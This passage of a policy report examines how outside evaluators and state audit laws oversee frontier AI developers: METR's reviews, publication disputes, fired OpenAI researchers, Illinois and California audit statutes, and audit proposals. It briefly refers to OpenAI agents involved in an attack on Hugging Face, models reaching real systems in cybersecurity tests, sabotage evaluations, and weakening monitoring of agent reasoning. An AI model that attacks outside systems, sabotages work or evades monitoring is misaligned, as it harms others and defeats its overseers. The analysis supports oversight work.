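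METR's harshest published verdict came on May 8, 2026, when it decided that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. Anthropic had relied on its survey of staff about Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

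None of these reviews is known to have changed a rating, and they came too late to affect a launch. METR's review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 came out a month after the report, when customers were already using the model. The criticism in May may have had a slower effect, since Anthropic later gave METR much better access to study the same subject, but there is no public evidence that the criticism led to that access.

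A review can also leave gaps in the evidence unexamined. The February report relied substantially on non-public material, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

Disclosure terms have since improved, at least for METR. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, but METR needed their approval to disclose any non-public information. By November, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence.

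### Control over publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5, more than three weeks after the pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently moved past that demand.

Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it confirmed that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied that it wanted approval over the full text of reports. The sources are anonymous, but Anthropic's account is closer to theirs than it first seems, because approving new evaluators' reports is a form of editorial control.

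A company that controls evaluators' access can influence their report without editing it. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI for their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but spent six days there over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. In response to OpenAI's feedback, they edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents shaped their decisions about drafting and redaction.

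This is a reasonable worry, and it didn't stop them from publishing findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But a report written partly to keep companies willing to invite evaluators is likely to be less critical than one by an investigator with a legal right to access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

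### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

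All three dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property.

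Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't specified what information the researchers mishandled. It may have legitimate reasons not to discuss former employees in detail. Both accounts could be partly true, since a person whose job is to talk to evaluators can easily overstep a limit that nobody has stated.

The effect on other staff doesn't depend much on OpenAI's motive. An employee who saw Korbak lose his job will probably hesitate to tell Apollo something awkward, especially if Apollo must ask OpenAI to confirm it. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows them. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but the company signed METR up again in November.

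### Trade secrets and security

The companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could accidentally carry an idea from one to the other. Anthropic deals with this by walling off the embedded team, even from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects. Some information could also help criminals or hostile states.

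Reuters reported that two further measures were under discussion. One would have company employees observe embedded teams, which would protect secrets but make private interviews impossible. The other would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If this rule applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other organisations could replace it.

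Anthropic said its redactions to METR's November report were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers who worry about the pace of AI development have some reason to sympathize, since publishing a recipe for faster research would help everyone speed up. But when the question is how much AI accelerates research, the evidence of danger may also be the trade secret. A second evaluator could read the unredacted version and report whether the conclusions follow and whether every redaction was necessary, without revealing anything to competitors.

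Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Banks can keep information from the public because the regulator sees it and can act on it. METR's only power is to publish what it finds, and each redaction weakens that power.

### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs uses the same comparison against Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag that large banks get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and warns that conclusions about anything it didn't reach would be "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Krell's company sells security services, but his objection is fair. In the same article, John Strand of Black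 Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

A small team can find weaknesses, as the pilot showed, and can also check whether a problem is common. If evaluators read 300 randomly chosen records and find no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, however large the company is.

Rare failures are much harder. In Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests, models reached real systems about once in 47,000 runs. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case in a random sample, the number of runs n that evaluators must read is given by

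1 − (1 − 1/47,000)ⁿ = 0.95

which comes to about 141,000. Six people who each read 50 records a day would need 470 working days, and Apollo's team has four months.

Evaluators can narrow the search to suspicious records or have AI models do most of the reading. Both save a lot of time, but a narrow search misses problems nobody thought to look for, and an AI reader may miss what a person would notice. More staff would help too. Krell's test is whether Anthropic adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

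## Laws and proposals for auditing AI developers

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, so outside scrutiny won't depend entirely on invitations like those METR and Apollo Research received. But developers will choose and pay their auditors, and the audits will mostly test whether a company followed rules it wrote. A briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), describes the requirement as having "no analog in California or New York law".

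### What Illinois auditors will check

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Its audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The auditor must determine whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by a model,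 such as expert-level help with a weapon or escape from its developer's control.

Under the Act, developers write the frameworks they are audited against. A framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds and the security of model weights, but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. If the developer raises a threshold, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and the auditor then checks compliance with the new version. This kind of audit wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It would have been more useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an independent auditor would have had to decide what OpenAI's framework required.

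The mandatory audit doesn't cover Section 15, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether a company reported them all. The definition of an incident is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury or meets one of the other definitions.

Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can make them read the material on its premises and forbid notes and copies. The Act doesn't mention staff interviews or tests of the model, and an uncooperative developer could argue that neither counts as "materials". But auditors must describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, so the public should be able to tell if an auditor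 only read documents.

### The auditor's independence

In Illinois, an AI developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Even Gujarat's old audit system limited how long a firm could audit the same plant and let the regulator disqualify bad auditors, but Illinois has neither rule.

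The Act also allows rating shopping. A developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. But if the auditor shares a critical draft, the developer could end the contract before the final report arrives and hire someone else. The Act wouldn't require it to disclose the draft or the dismissal. Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to announce when they change financial auditors and disclose certain disagreements with the former auditor. A similar rule would place very little burden on AI developers.

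The table compares the Illinois law with two California laws from September 2026, which regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire an auditor? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Who picks the auditor? | The developer | The client | The client |
| Who pays? | The developer, whatever the result | Usually the client | Usually the client, at market rates and whatever the result |
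| What evidence must the auditor see? | All materials reasonably necessary | No right of access, but the auditor must report gaps | No right of access |
| Who checks the auditor? | No one under the Act | A state agency that investigates complaints | A state agency that designates qualified auditors |
| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted report | The auditor's registration details | The criteria for designation |
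| What does a false statement cost? | The developer pays up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that | The auditor can lose its registration and face referral to the attorney general | The auditor can lose its designation |

The Illinois fines are too small to deter a large company. The maximum first fine is $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for any company subject to the audit, since they all have revenue of more than $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. If a developer gained $50 million by launching early on a false statement, that fine would take back only 2% of the gain, even if the state was certain to catch it. A scandal could cost the developer far more in lost customers. The Act also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That is fair to a developer that turns out to be wrong, but the state may struggle to prove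 that an optimistic judgement was dishonest.

Only the Illinois attorney general can seek these fines, and the Act gives that office no clear right to read the whole audit. The developer sends the state a redacted copy, and officials who ask for access get the report "with redactions". Another provision exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to have some unredacted reports. The attorney general could presumably demand the full text in a lawsuit, but may need to read it first to decide whether to sue. The auditor's lead member must sign a certification of the results, but the auditor faces no fine under the Act if that certification is false.

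### Laws and agreements without a required audit

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely followed the definitions and structure of both laws but added an audit requirement. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York's maximum fines are the same as those in Illinois. Developers must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, so a company can comply by truthfully reporting that it used none.

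The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on testing. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test models that could cause large-scale harm. The developers choose the evaluators. They can skip the outside tests if they can't find qualified evaluators after a proper search, or if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. An argument like Anthropic's, that Opus 5 was no more capable than Fable 5, could help decide whether a model gets outside tests.

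The results go to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that gives regulators misleading information in response to a formal request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, 600 times the maximum first fine in Illinois.

President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord sets no penalty for breaking it, but a company that falsely claimed to comply could still violate investor or consumer protection laws.

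Signing the Accord probably won't excuse a company from the Illinois audit, because the Accord is a voluntary promise. Illinois can let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state law, but only if the federal document requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

### California's rules for auditors

SB 813 originally offered developers legal protection for getting their AI certified. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described the original bill as giving civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private organisation had certified. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the wording of an early version under which courts would have presumed that a certified model's developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise.

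The final law offers developers much less protection. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This protects victims, because a developer can't buy a certificate from a lenient auditor and expect it to decide the case. But it also gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit.

By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also write procedures for suspending them or ending their designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports, or poor cybersecurity. Designated organisations will report each year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding. They don't have to publish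 their audit results.

From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to sell or conduct audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The rules, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work. An audit team also can't include anyone who helped run the relevant part of the client's business in the previous 12 months. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state.

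Auditors can join the registry without passing a test or otherwise proving their competence. They supply their contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and an account of their procedures. The agency gives auditors a chance to fix a violation before removing them from the registry. Licensed accountants can meet the rules on independence and reporting by following their own professional standards, which cover honesty and conflicts of interest but weren't written for testing AI models.

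An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of finishing an audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the developer could therefore write a favorable report and apply as soon as the audit ends.

However, AB 1405 does require auditors to describe anything within the audit's scope that they didn't assess, and any material gaps in their evidence or access. This information would be very useful to outsiders, but the report goes only to the client. Illinois requires publication but doesn't explicitly require a list of gaps. A law that required both publication and a list of gaps would be better than either.

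### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that every audit state how much confidence it can support. At AAL-1, the first of the paper's four AI Assurance Levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for frontier developers in general.

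AAL-2 is its near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At this level, auditors get more confidential information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust, and assess risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-3 and AAL-4 they take still less for granted. To rule out deception at AAL-4, they would have to be confident that the company hadn't withheld any important model or set of records, which may be why that level isn't feasible yet.

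Auditors need more access at higher levels. Depending on the audit, this could include a model's internal workings, its training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. An Illinois audit is harder to assign a level because it covers the company's controls as well as its models, but mostly checks whether the company followed its own framework.

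### Safeguards against box-ticking

Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to keep audits from becoming a paperwork exercise. Auditors should choose their own measures instead of just confirming that the company passed its own tests, and they should be able to widen the audit when they find something unexpected. They should also protect the criteria against gaming. Companies could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions.

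Audit findings would expire automatically when an important assumption stopped being true, and a major release or serious incident would require a new review. This would be much better than an annual audit. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between February and November 2026, so a report finished that January would have covered none of them.

To make auditors more independent, the paper recommends that they disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees auditors of US listed companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Illinois has no such body. California's agency could become a weak version of one, but AB 1405 expressly provides for investigations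 only after a complaint, so the agency may never examine an audit if no one involved complains.

The paper's contributors, not all of whom endorse everything in it, include people at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all benefit from greater demand for audits. This is a reason to be sceptical of the paper's call for more private auditing. There is less reason to doubt its proposed restrictions on auditors, which would make these organisations' work harder.

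Anthropic has also proposed a mandatory system. Its June 2026 plan, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would require developers to hire an independent evaluator to review their risk reports. Evaluators would see the unredacted reports and judge whether the public version's redactions were appropriate. They would have to protect confidential details such as model architecture, but could generally publish anything else, including concerns about how the developer had treated them.

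The terms Anthropic gave SecureBio and METR that autumn seem more restrictive than its own plan would allow. The company may have thought that weapons and AI research needed more protection than other subjects. But a law based on its plan would improve on what it has offered voluntarily, because evaluators wouldn't have to negotiate the right to criticise the company.

### Licensed private auditors

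Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, wants governments to set safety standards and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Scholl notes that Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar idea in 2023. In the version Scholl outlines, the government sets standards for outcomes, such as a maximum level of risk, and leaves the methods to the licensed organisations. Developers volunteer for certification in exchange for some protection from lawsuits. An organisation that fails to ensure the required outcomes can lose its licence.

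Supporters of this system argue that private organisations can hire experts and update their tests faster than a government agency can. If several of them compete, each has a reason to find better ways of measuring safety. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also hopes that independent organisations could "insulate the facts" from political decisions about what to do with them.

Scholl doubts that facts can be insulated in this way, and points out that good evidence hasn't kept vaccines out of politics. He mainly objects that developers choose their auditor. An auditor gains nothing from developing a stricter test if its clients then leave for a competitor that is faster, cheaper and satisfied with the legal minimum. As he describes it, Fathom's proposal also omits Hadfield and Clark's idea of letting the private regulator impose meaningful penalties short of dropping a paying client.

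Scholl doubts that the risk of losing a licence would stop auditors from being lenient, because punishment in similar markets has come too late or been too small. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its customers after the Enron scandal, but governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left.

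The disagreement therefore depends on whether the state can detect leniency and punish it before it becomes profitable. Suppose a lenient auditor earns an extra g dollars a year from clients that a strict one would lose, and the state takes away a licence worth L after T years. If the auditor cares only about money, leniency pays when

g × T > L

An auditor that earns an extra $5 million a year by being lenient, and risks losing a licence worth $25 million, profits if the state takes more than five years to act. The credit rating agencies faced penalties for their mortgage ratings after about a decade, and on that timescale Scholl would be right. Supporters would have the better argument if back-checks exposed lenient auditors within two years.

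California's law is a poor test of the theory because it lacks both the safety standards that supporters want auditors to enforce and the legal protection that was supposed to attract developers. A June 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a commission to set both minimum standards and more demanding ones. The final law has no commission, and the agency only writes criteria for auditors. If few developers ask for a designation, it may have little value, and the threat of losing it would then be weak too.

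As Scholl objects, random assignment would remove auditors' incentive to improve. But a public body could give more audits to the organisations whose findings held up best in back-checks. Suppose an auditor could save $200,000 by skipping tests, but would lose a $2 million assignment the next year if a back-check exposed it. Skipping tests would lose the auditor money on average if the chance of exposure was above 10%. Auditors would then compete on accuracy, at least for test scores and logs that someone can recheck.

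For the system to work as its supporters hope, a law would need to stop developers from choosing their own auditors, or at least require disclosure when they dismiss one. It would also need to require regular back-checks, promptly suspend inaccurate auditors, and impose fines or liability on auditors who knowingly certify something false. SB 813 requires procedures for suspending auditors, and AB 1405 allows referral to the attorney general, but neither includes the other provisions.

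### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can expose a false rating even when the auditor is lenient or never sees the evidence. An Illinois law bars developers from punishing staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting concerns to the attorney general, the state's emergency management agency or a federal authority. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken that law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law also protects reports to managers and to colleagues with the authority to investigate.

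Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who files one. Officers and directors receive the reports at least quarterly, except any that accuse them. These rules could have helped at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when staff saw alarming behaviour by its agents weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A report to the directors might have reached someone willing to stop the tests, although a quarterly summary could easily have arrived too late.

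The list of people employees can safely report to doesn't include the company's outside auditor. California's SB 53 has a similar list, so if OpenAI did dismiss Tomek Korbak for how he communicated with METR, the law may not protect those conversations. Adding auditors to the list would help them find evidence that a developer hadn't volunteered. AB 1405 does protect people who work for auditors, so an auditor's employee who is told to ignore a bad result could report the audit firm to the state.

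A vaguely written framework also makes a developer harder to audit and its employees less safe when they speak up. Suppose an engineer learns that managers switched off a monitoring system for a week. If the company promised continuous monitoring in its framework, it has probably broken the Act, and the engineer can report it. If it promised only "appropriate" monitoring, it is much less clear that it broke any rule.

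The Illinois law also has some technical weaknesses. It doesn't list retaliation among the violations that can lead to a fine, and it creates no right for individuals to sue, so a dismissed employee would have to rely on other laws, such as the state's general Whistleblower Act. By contrast, California's SB 53 allows courts to award legal fees to employees who sue successfully. This matters more for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both based in California.

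The Illinois Act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 covers how the Act relates to other laws. Other exemptions may still keep the reports confidential, but legislators could easily correct the section number before employees have to rely on the exemption.
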